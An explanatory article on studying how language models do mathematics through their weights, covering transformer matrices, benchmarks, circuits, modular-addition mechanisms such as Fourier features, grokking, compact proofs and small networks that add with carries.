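# How language models do mathematics, studied through their weights

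## What does it mean to study a model's mathematics through its weights?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns to do this without hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights or parameters, until the predictions are good, then leaves them fixed. The code that uses the weights is short, similar across models, and contains no instructions for carrying a digit or solving for x, so if a model can add 36 and 47, what it learned about addition is in the weights. Research on a model's mathematics through its weights examines and alters these numbers to find out what procedure the model has learned, or at least which weights that procedure depends on.

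### Weights and activations

While a model processes a prompt, it computes many temporary numbers called activations. In the equation y = 3x, the 3 is a weight, which stays the same for every input, and x and y are activations, which change with the input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares the weights to a compiled program (machine instructions with no readable source code) and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs.

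Most research on the insides of models has studied activations. *Paper Summary* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for studying the weights because activations are the inputs and outputs of a computation, and knowing them does not yet explain the computation. The weights are also a finite description of what the model does on any prompt, while recorded activations cover only the prompts that someone tried. But as Olah points out, a weight only links earlier activations to later ones, so nobody can interpret it without knowing what those activations stand for. This is why weight-level studies usually run the model on some sums or word problems as well.

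### The weight matrices of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix gives a new vector, and most of a transformer's computation consists of this operation. The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and a recent survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

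The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each position in the prompt starts with its token's vector, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total at each position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward block) each compute something from the stream and add the result to it. Layers can only add to the stream, so to erase something, a layer has to add its negative.

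Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "5 + 3 =" the answer has to come out at the last position, and only attention can bring the 5 and the 3 there. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix turns the stream at position i into a vector $W_Q x_i$, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position j up to that point into $W_K x_j$. The better these two vectors line up, the larger the share $A_{ij}$ that position j has in what the head collects for position i. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the content to send, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts it into something to add to the stream:

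$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

So query and key settle where information comes from, while value and output settle what travels.

The MLP block handles each position separately. In many recent models it has three matrices, gate, up and down (older designs do without the gate):

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

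The gate and up matrices each turn the stream vector into a longer one. SiLU is a fixed function that pushes negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The symbol ⊙ means that the two long vectors are multiplied entry by entry, so the gate scales each entry of the other vector. The down matrix then maps the product back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the long vector is an MLP neuron. Its weights are a row of the gate matrix and a row of the up matrix, which read from the stream, and a column of the down matrix, which writes to it.

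After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token using those scores.

### Rank, singular values and principal directions

A weight matrix in a real model has millions of entries, and reading them one by one is hopeless. Linear algebra offers a better way in, starting from the simplest non-zero matrix, which has rank one. For example:

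$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a vector by $M_1$ takes its dot product with (1, 2) and scales (3, 1) by the result. The input (2, 1) gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so the output is (12, 4). The input (2, −1) gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is (0, 0). The output is always a multiple of (3, 1), and it depends only on the part of the input that lies along (1, 2). Researchers say that the matrix reads the direction (1, 2) and writes the direction (3, 1).

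Now add a much smaller rank-one matrix that reads (2, −1) and writes (−1, 3), each at right angles to its counterpart in $M_1$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\1&2\end{pmatrix}+0.1\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\6&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.8&6.1\\1.6&1.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The four numbers on the right give no hint of how they came about. Singular value decomposition recovers the two parts. It expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

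$$W=\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

where the reading directions $v_i$ all have length one and stand at right angles to each other, the writing directions $u_i$ do too, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive numbers in descending order that give the size of each piece. The number of pieces is the rank. For M the rank is 2 and the singular values are about 7.07 and 0.71. Measured by the sum of squared entries, the first piece accounts for 99% of the matrix (50 out of 50.5).

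The directions that go with the largest singular values are called the principal directions. Dropping the pieces with small singular values leaves a low-rank approximation of the matrix, often a close one. But a small piece can still be important. If the inputs that M receives in practice lie along (2, −1), the tiny second piece produces all of the output.

Rank also shows how narrow some channels in a transformer are. Elhage and colleagues note that an attention head often operates in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so the product $W_O W_V$ has at most that rank, even when the residual stream is thousands of entries wide.

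### Which abilities count as mathematical reasoning

Suppose that Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. To find her pay, a solver has to set up the expression 12 × 50/60 and then calculate its value, 10. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, where they measured the two skills separately in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, open model families from Meta and Alibaba, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one condition the model had to give only the expression, and in another it received the expression and had to give only its value.

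When the models had to answer at once, they were better at finding the expression than at evaluating it. Letting them write out intermediate steps raised their accuracy at evaluating by 58.7 percentage points, averaged over four of the models. The gain in finding the expression was 17.6 points, and only 6.7 when letters replaced the numbers. Without written steps, the 8-billion-parameter Llama still found the right expression in letters only 45.7% of the time, and the largest Qwen 76.8%. A wrong answer to a word problem can therefore come from failing to find the expression or from failing to evaluate it, and a study that finds "the weights for mathematics" may have found only the weights for multiplication.

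Harder problems also require the ability to write a long solution in which each step builds on results from several lines earlier. Three benchmarks recur in this research, and they weight these abilities differently.

GSM8K, introduced by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. GSM8K mainly tests whether a model can choose the right steps. How much it also tests exact calculation, with modest numbers, depends on whether the model has a calculator. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models one because calculation errors were so common. Written steps also mattered a lot, as a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly.

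*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Standard school methods do not solve most of them, so the benchmark leans towards algebraic manipulation and longer solutions. The best model of 2021 scored 6.9%, while a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90% on a sample of 20 problems. Oddly, letting those early models write out a solution first made their answers worse, so it seems that models had to learn to use their own working.

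AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, supplies some of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, and researchers also use each year's exam as a separate test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, places it among the "medium-hard" school competitions in *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. AIME mostly tests the ability to work through long solutions. Each exam has only 15 problems, so a single problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points, and small differences between scores are not very reliable.

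The usual score on all three counts only final answers. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, that such a score doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way to the answer or matched a familiar pattern, and that overlap between training data and test problems can inflate it.

### Where the weights come from

A model acquires its weights in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it produces its own solutions, and training raises the probability of those whose answers pass an automatic check. Mathematics suits RLVR because such checks are easy to build. For instance, Hendrycks and colleagues put every final answer in the MATH dataset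 inside a marked box and set rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, so a program can grade the answers.

### What researchers do with weights

The most direct approach is to examine the values and structure of the weights and work out what algorithm they implement. Researchers would like to know this algorithm, but the approach has progressed furthest in very small networks.

In larger models, researchers more often remove weights or rescale them. Ablation means setting a weight, a direction, a neuron or a whole layer to zero, or to some neutral value, and seeing what the model can no longer do. Researchers do this to find which weights an ability depends on, and methods such as MathNeuro do so for mathematics in particular. The results show where the weights are but not how they produce the ability. Researchers also need to test other abilities as a control, since an ablation that removes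 a model's arithmetic may remove its grammar too.

In decomposition, researchers split a matrix into simpler pieces and check whether each piece does one recognisable job. Singular value decomposition is the classic method, but its pieces don't necessarily match the model's own working parts. Goodfire instead trains rank-one pieces to match those parts, and has so far done this in a model with 67 million parameters.

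Finally, researchers can compare the weights before and after a stage of training to see what SFT or RLVR changed. The difference is easy to compute, but researchers can read too much into it, because a weight can change a lot without affecting any answer. In the convincing comparisons, researchers also undo or transplant the change and test the model again.

### Circuits

Much of what we know about arithmetic inside language models comes from related research on circuits. A circuit is a set of model parts, such as heads and MLP blocks, and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give the usual test, which counts a circuit as faithful if the model still shows the behaviour when researchers knock out all the other connections.

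Circuit studies typically start with a narrow behaviour and pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Cheng and colleagues paired short stories with the same numbers, 5 and 3, where in one story somebody buys more of something (5 + 3 = 8) and in the other somebody eats some (5 − 3 = 2). They ran the model on both and stored the activations. Then they ran the subtraction story again, replaced a single activation with the stored one from the addition story, and measured how far the output moved back towards 8. This step is activation patching. If LD is the model's preference for 8 over 2 (the difference between their scores), the effect of a patch is

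$$e=\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{subtraction}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{addition}}-\text{LD}_{\text{subtraction}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the addition answer completely. Repeating this for every layer shows where the operation matters. In Llama-3 8B, the choice between plus and minus reached the last position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the MLP block at layer 18 had a peak effect on the result. Patching in the activation from a problem in letters whose answer was x − y turned the model's 8 into a 2. These were problems of one or two steps, since models often fail longer ones when they have to answer at once.

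Patching changes activations but not weights, so its findings hold for the kind of prompt the researchers chose. It also takes a lot of compute because each replacement needs its own run of the model. For large models, researchers often use faster approximations to narrow down the candidates.

### How far these models are from the strongest ones

Nearly all the evidence about mathematics in models' weights comes from small networks and from open models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is more than 90 times as many as the largest of those open models.

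The gap in ability is even wider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The leading American laboratories generally keep the weights of such systems on private servers. It is unknown whether the steps that Cheng and colleagues traced through Llama-3 8B also take place inside Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine its weights to find out.

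## Can an algorithm be read directly from the weights of a small network?

Researchers have come close to a complete reading for one task, modular addition. In this task, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and sums wrap around to 0 when they reach p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p = 12 and 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 and worked out from its weights how it finds the answers.

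The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, each number was a single token, and the training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per number. The transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, where a wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable size in the trained matrix, whereas a random matrix would contain all of them in similar amounts. The later parts of the network used five of the six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). In effect, the embedding placed each number a on a few circles, at the point with coordinates cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which researchers call Fourier features.

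The output side had the same structure. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a single matrix that maps neurons to answers. This matrix was very nearly rank 10, with one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of its size.

### How cosine weights add two numbers

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron in it has an input weight for every possible first number a, an input weight for every possible second number b, and an output weight for every possible answer c. After training, each of these three lists is approximately a wave, and all three have the same frequency k. With θ = 2πk/p, the weights are

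$$u(a)=\cos(\theta a+\alpha),\qquad v(b)=\cos(\theta b+\beta),\qquad w(c)=\cos(\theta c+\gamma)$$

The phases α, β and γ fix where each wave starts. They differ from neuron to neuron, but in every neuron γ = α + β. Swaroop (2026) checked this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, using networks with p = 97 and 256 neurons. Among the neurons with one clearly dominant frequency, the three frequencies always matched, and the correlation between γ and α + β was 0.9986.

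For the pair (a, b), the neuron adds u(a) and v(b) and applies a nonlinear function to the result. This is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, but squaring makes the algebra shorter. Write A = θa + α and B = θb + β. The square of cos A + cos B contains the term 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B), and the first part of this already depends on the sum a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives

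$$\cos(\theta(a+b)+\alpha+\beta)\,\cos(\theta c+\alpha+\beta)=\tfrac12\cos(\theta(a+b-c))+\tfrac12\cos(\theta(a+b+c)+2\alpha+2\beta)$$

In the first term on the right the phases have cancelled, because γ = α + β, so every neuron of frequency k contributes the same amount. The second term still contains the phases. It is positive in some neurons and negative in others, and it adds up to almost nothing over many neurons with evenly spread phases. The other terms of the square disappear in the same way if α and β vary independently. That leaves a score for each answer c of

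$$\text{score}(c)\;\propto\;\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

An experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the use of squaring here. They trained a network with ReLU (p = 23, 512 neurons), then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. The computation needs only the part of the function that gives the same output for x and −x. ReLU equals (x + |x|)/2, so it contains such a part, |x|/2.

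In Swaroop's ReLU networks, the input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between two values, than to cosines. The main Fourier component of a square wave is a cosine of the same frequency and phase, so the derivation still holds approximately. Networks that Swaroop built by hand with 256 ReLU neurons were slightly more accurate with square input waves (98.5%) than with cosines (97.9%).

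Now take 5 + 4 with p = 7, where the right answer is 2. The score of any other answer depends only on its distance from 2 around the clock:

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| All three | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.62 against 1 for the right one, so a little noise could change which answer scores highest. For larger p the margin almost vanishes (with p = 113, the neighbours score 0.998). With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores −0.5, because the waves peak together only at the right answer. A network can work with only some of the frequencies. If the five frequencies in Nanda's transformer had equal weight, the neighbouring answers would score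 about −2 against 5 for the right one, although some other wrong answers would score closer to 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether their transformer relies on this sum. The formula with five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores across all pairs and answers. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the model's error rose considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten cosine and sine directions from the neurons' output made the model worse than one that gives all 113 answers equal probability. These ablations are the strongest evidence in the study, because the formula could fit the scores well even if the model didn't use it.

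### The clock and the pizza

Other networks may reach the same answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared two transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda's network. The other had constant attention, which could only average the vectors of the two numbers. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues argued that the networks then followed different algorithms.

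The clock algorithm, which they attributed to the network with ordinary attention, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying their sines and cosines, because cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb. Attention can do this multiplication because it scales the content from one position by a share that depends on other inputs. The scores are then the sum of cosines derived above.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

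$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. To find the slice, the MLP doubles the angle, which gives answer c the score

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\theta(a+b-c))$$

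The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Other frequencies compensate. For 0 + 3 with p = 7, the factor is only 0.22 at k = 1, but 0.90 at k = 2 and 0.62 at k = 3. The right answer still scores 1.75 in total, and no wrong answer scores more than 0.22.

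The factor also follows from the algebra of the single neuron. If a network adds the vectors of a and b before passing the sum to the neurons, the same weights apply to both numbers, so α = β and the output phase is twice the input phase. Some terms that cancelled before no longer cancel, and the total becomes cos²(θ(a − b)/2) cos(θ(a + b − c)). With ReLU, the absolute value replaces the square.

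Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embedding matrix to two principal directions, which leaves a single circle. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles, and its scores depended much less on a − b.

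Later studies have questioned the split. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed 703 trained networks, grouping the neurons by frequency. In both the ordinary and the constant-attention designs, each neuron's phases for a and b were nearly equal, which produces the pizza's disc. They also downloaded one of Zhong's clock networks and found the same disc at the input to its neurons. Only networks with separate weights for the two numbers, such as Swaroop's, differed clearly. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

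The scores can also be misleading, because a network can compute by the pizza method and still produce scores that look like the clock's. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the full scores of a constant-attention network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). Most of the network's neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, and this wave raises the right answer's score exactly where the pizza factor is close to zero. Zhong's single-circle test would have removed the second wave, so the two results are compatible.

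*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what the two have in common. With p = 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to numbers 4 away, because 59/15 is about 4. A group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Groups with other frequencies narrow it to different sets, and the right answer is the candidate that all the sets share. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others.

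Yip and colleagues also filled a gap in the earlier readings. Nanda and Zhong had established what the MLP produces by running it on every pair, without explaining how its neurons get there. In a pizza network, a neuron with input phase φ has output phase 2φ, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The sum over neurons is therefore close to an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under the curve:

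$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(\theta c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(\theta(a+b-c))$$

Here the weights alone give the widths and positions of the rectangles, and the result matched the integral with an actual error of only 3 to 5%.

### Grokking

Networks learning modular addition often soon answer every training example correctly but fail on pairs outside the training data, sometimes for thousands of steps. Then their accuracy on the unseen pairs rises abruptly to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

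Since Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies their network ended up using, they could look for those frequencies in earlier versions of it. They removed the five frequencies from the scores at each stage and measured how much worse the network did on its training data. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorised, and removing the frequencies made little difference. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage, although accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor, so the wave-based mechanism was forming well before that accuracy improved. The accuracy rose suddenly afterwards, while weight decay, a part of the training rule that keeps shrinking all weights, was removing the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, there was no delay.

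Swaroop found the mechanism in networks that never generalised. The networks trained on 30% of all pairs, and in the hardest condition 30% of the training labels were wrong. Networks in that condition got 0.40% of unseen pairs right. Swaroop extracted each neuron's dominant frequency and three phases, discarded everything else, and rebuilt the network with ideal square waves at the input and cosines at the output, all of equal height. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. The method also worked on networks that had just finished memorising clean labels. These got no unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions got 85.2%.

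The same procedure gave about 1% accuracy, which is chance, when applied to random weights, so the frequencies and phases must have come from the trained weights. Swaroop supplied the rest by assuming that every neuron should be a single clean wave and giving all neurons equal strength. When Swaroop instead kept the learned strengths and offsets of networks that had just memorised their training data, the rebuilt versions did worse, at between 37% and 63% depending on the label noise. These networks therefore already had the right phases but could not yet use them to add.

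### Why training finds waves

Cosine weights can solve modular addition, but this doesn't explain why training produces them. To study this, He et al. wrote a neuron's random starting weights as a mixture of all frequencies and tracked each frequency through training. If the starting weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect each other at first. Each grows at a rate that depends on its own size and on how far its output phase is from twice its input phase. Training also rotates the phases towards that relation. The frequency that starts large and with its phases close to that relation grows faster and faster until it dominates the neuron. Different neurons end up with different frequencies because their random starting weights differ.

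This analysis assumes from the start that waves are the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data. Its probability signatures are tables of conditional probabilities, such as the probability of each pair of b and answer given a. If p = 7 and a = 2, the examples pair b = 0 with the answer 2, b = 1 with 3, and so on, which is a shift by two places. Every value of a gives such a shift. Waves are the only patterns that every shift moves along without changing their shape (mathematically, they are the shared eigenvectors of all the shifts). The tables appear in the equations for how small weights change in training, so these equations separate into one independent set per frequency.

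Within each set, the growth of each of a neuron's three waves depends on the product of the other two. In the simplest case, where the phases have lined up and all three waves have the same size x, the equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x$$

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. Without weight decay, growth is explosive. If C = 1 and two frequencies start at sizes 2 and 1, then by time 0.45 they have reached 20 and about 1.8, so a twofold lead has become elevenfold. With weight decay, a wave grows only if x is larger than λ/C, and otherwise shrinks to nothing.

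Wang and colleagues saw the effect of this threshold in networks trained on 80% of all pairs, with a tenth of the training labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training labels, including the false ones, and failed on unseen pairs. With a decay of 0.0001, it learned the false labels but also generalised. At 0.0005 it generalised and ignored the false labels, and at 0.001 it learned nothing. The same method correctly predicted which frequency would appear in networks trained on XOR, a different operation. The derivation covers two-layer networks with small starting weights and mainly describes early training.

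### What a proof from the weights certifies

A reading of the weights can be wrong in places nobody checked. One way to test it is to use it in a mathematical proof about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to an average accuracy of 99.92%.

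The proofs certify a minimum accuracy for one particular set of weights, over all possible inputs. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and an argument that this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations and requires no understanding of the network.

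Understanding how a network works allows a shorter proof of its accuracy. In these networks, attention strongly favours larger numbers, and the head copies the number it attends to. The matrix that sets the attention scores is nearly rank one, with a largest singular value about 600 times the second. A proof that used part of this structure needed about 34 million operations and certified 95.3% accuracy on average. A shorter proof, with about 2 million operations, certified 70.2%. When Gross and colleagues left out a step of the shorter proof that relied on knowing which parts of the computation barely vary, the certified accuracy fell to 34.9%.

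The proofs lose accuracy because they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Small unexplained parts of several matrices could in principle all push towards a wrong answer, and unless this can be ruled out, the certified accuracy can drop to almost nothing. The bound therefore also measures the quality of the explanation. At the same proof length, Gross and colleagues certified higher accuracy for networks whose attention matrix was closer to rank one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods. A weak bound is hard to interpret, though, because the fault may lie in the explanation or in the mathematics used to bound the error.

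For modular addition, Yip and colleagues used the integral to derive a guaranteed limit on the MLP's relative error without running it on all input pairs. The limit was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, more than ten times the actual error of 0.03 to 0.05. Any limit below 1 is informative, but this one covers only the MLP's error and does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. The explanation also fit some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies.

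### Why modular addition can be read so completely

The task is unusually convenient to study. It has so few inputs that researchers can check any claim against all of them. Each number is a single token, so the network doesn't have to handle digits or carries. The network has only one layer and does no other task, and weight decay removes much of what the task doesn't need. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that their analysis took a great deal of manual work.

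The most important advantage may be that mathematicians already knew the right way to write the weights down. Without it, an algorithm can look less readable than it is, as happened with networks that multiply modulo p. Earlier studies applied the ordinary Fourier transform to these networks, found all frequencies present, and took this as a sign of a different, less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows, for a one-layer transformer with p = 113, that this result came from using the wrong transform.

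Multiplication turns into addition when each number is written as a power. With p = 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 has an exponent. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, and adding them gives 3⁵ = 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12 on this clock. A Fourier transform over the exponents showed that the multiplication network's embedding had only a few frequencies and that its neurons fell into clear groups. Its weights were as orderly as an addition network's, but the order was invisible in the wrong basis. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach to other algebraic operations, also notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Anyone who studies a less familiar skill has to find a suitable basis first, and if they see no structure in the weights, they may just not have found the right basis yet.

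## How can weights add with carries, and does training find such weights?

Unlike modular addition with single-token numbers, ordinary addition goes column by column, and each column can affect the ones to its left. If the digits in a column add up to 10 or more, a 1 carries to the next column. If the digits there add up to 9, the carry makes the total 10, so another 1 carries to the column after that. In 99999 + 1, every column produces a carry and the answer is 100000, whereas 99998 + 1 has no carries and the answer is 99999.

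Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9, so in random sums a carry has a 1 in 10ᵏ chance of travelling on through k more columns. A network can therefore train on a great many sums that include very few long carries.

Writing order makes this worse, because language models normally write the highest digit first, and that digit may depend on the last digits of the question. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) proposed writing the units first, as people do on paper, so that each step needs only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. With the highest digit first, accuracy on three-digit sums levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 training examples.

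### Weights for one column

Let s be the total of one column, including any carry that comes in. It is a whole number between 0 and 19. Two ReLU neurons are enough to find the outgoing carry and the digit to write:

$$\text{carry}=\text{ReLU}(s-9)-\text{ReLU}(s-10),\qquad \text{digit}=s-10\cdot\text{carry}$$

| s | ReLU(s − 9) | ReLU(s − 10) | Carry | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
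| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both neurons read s with a weight of 1, and their offsets are −9 and −10. When s is above 10, their outputs grow at the same rate, so the difference between them stays at 1. If they write to the residual stream with weights of −10 and +10 respectively, they turn the s stored there into the digit.

The model still has to turn this value x into a score for each of the ten digit tokens. Hand-built networks often give digit d the score 2dx − d². This equals x² − (x − d)², so the digit closest to x gets the highest score. For x = 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8.

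### How attention finds the right digits

Suppose both numbers have ten digits, written units first, and "+" and "=" are one token each. Then the two digits in each column are 11 positions apart. If position i has the code (cos(2πi/11), sin(2πi/11)), which repeats every 11 positions, both digits have the same code.

When the model is about to write the digit for some column, the query matrix can rotate the current position's code by one step so it lines up with that column. The attention score is then largest for the two digits in the column, and 0.84 times as large for digits one column away. If the weights make the largest score 100, a digit one column away gets about one eight-millionth of a matching digit's attention. The two matching digits share the attention equally, so the head returns their average, and its output weights can double this to give the sum.

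The model can work out the carry from the answer digits it has already written. Suppose the previous column contained 7 and 5, which sum to 12. If no carry came into that column, the model wrote 2, and the difference between the sum and the written digit is 10. If a carry came in, the model wrote 3, and the difference is 9. When a column produces no carry, the difference is 0 or −1. A second head can fetch the previous column's digits, and two neurons can distinguish a difference of 9 or 10 from one of 0 or −1. The model uses only the previous column, but a carry can still travel any distance because each written digit already reflects the carry that came into its column.

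Another design avoids separate carries. Attention shares are proportional to e raised to the attention score, so if the score falls by ln 10 (about 2.3) from one digit to the next, each digit gets a tenth of the previous one's share. A head with these weights turns the digits 4, 7, 2 into a value proportional to 472. The model can then add the two numbers in one step and read off the digits of the total. This needs very precise arithmetic, since an ordinary 32-bit number holds only about seven digits.

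### AdderBoard

Both designs appear in AdderBoard, a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It grew out of an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who asked two coding agents to train such a network. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and OpenAI's Codex one with 1,644.

An entry must have at least one self-attention layer, write its answer token by token, and get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The code around it must not contain any logic specific to addition. One category is for weights found by a general training method, and the other is for weights that people or agents set by hand.

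A network could fail whenever a carry travelled on through three or more columns and still pass the 99% threshold, because it would get about 99.7% of random sums right. The contest's checking program also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries, and most of the leading entries score 100%.

The contest page lists a hand-coded network with 10 parameters and a trained one with 62, but smaller ones exist. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters that solved all 10,010 test sums. (Claude is Anthropic's language model.) *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026) describes a hand-coded network with 5 parameters, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes. The network has two attention heads and a position code that repeats every 11 tokens, and it computes the carry only from the digits already written.

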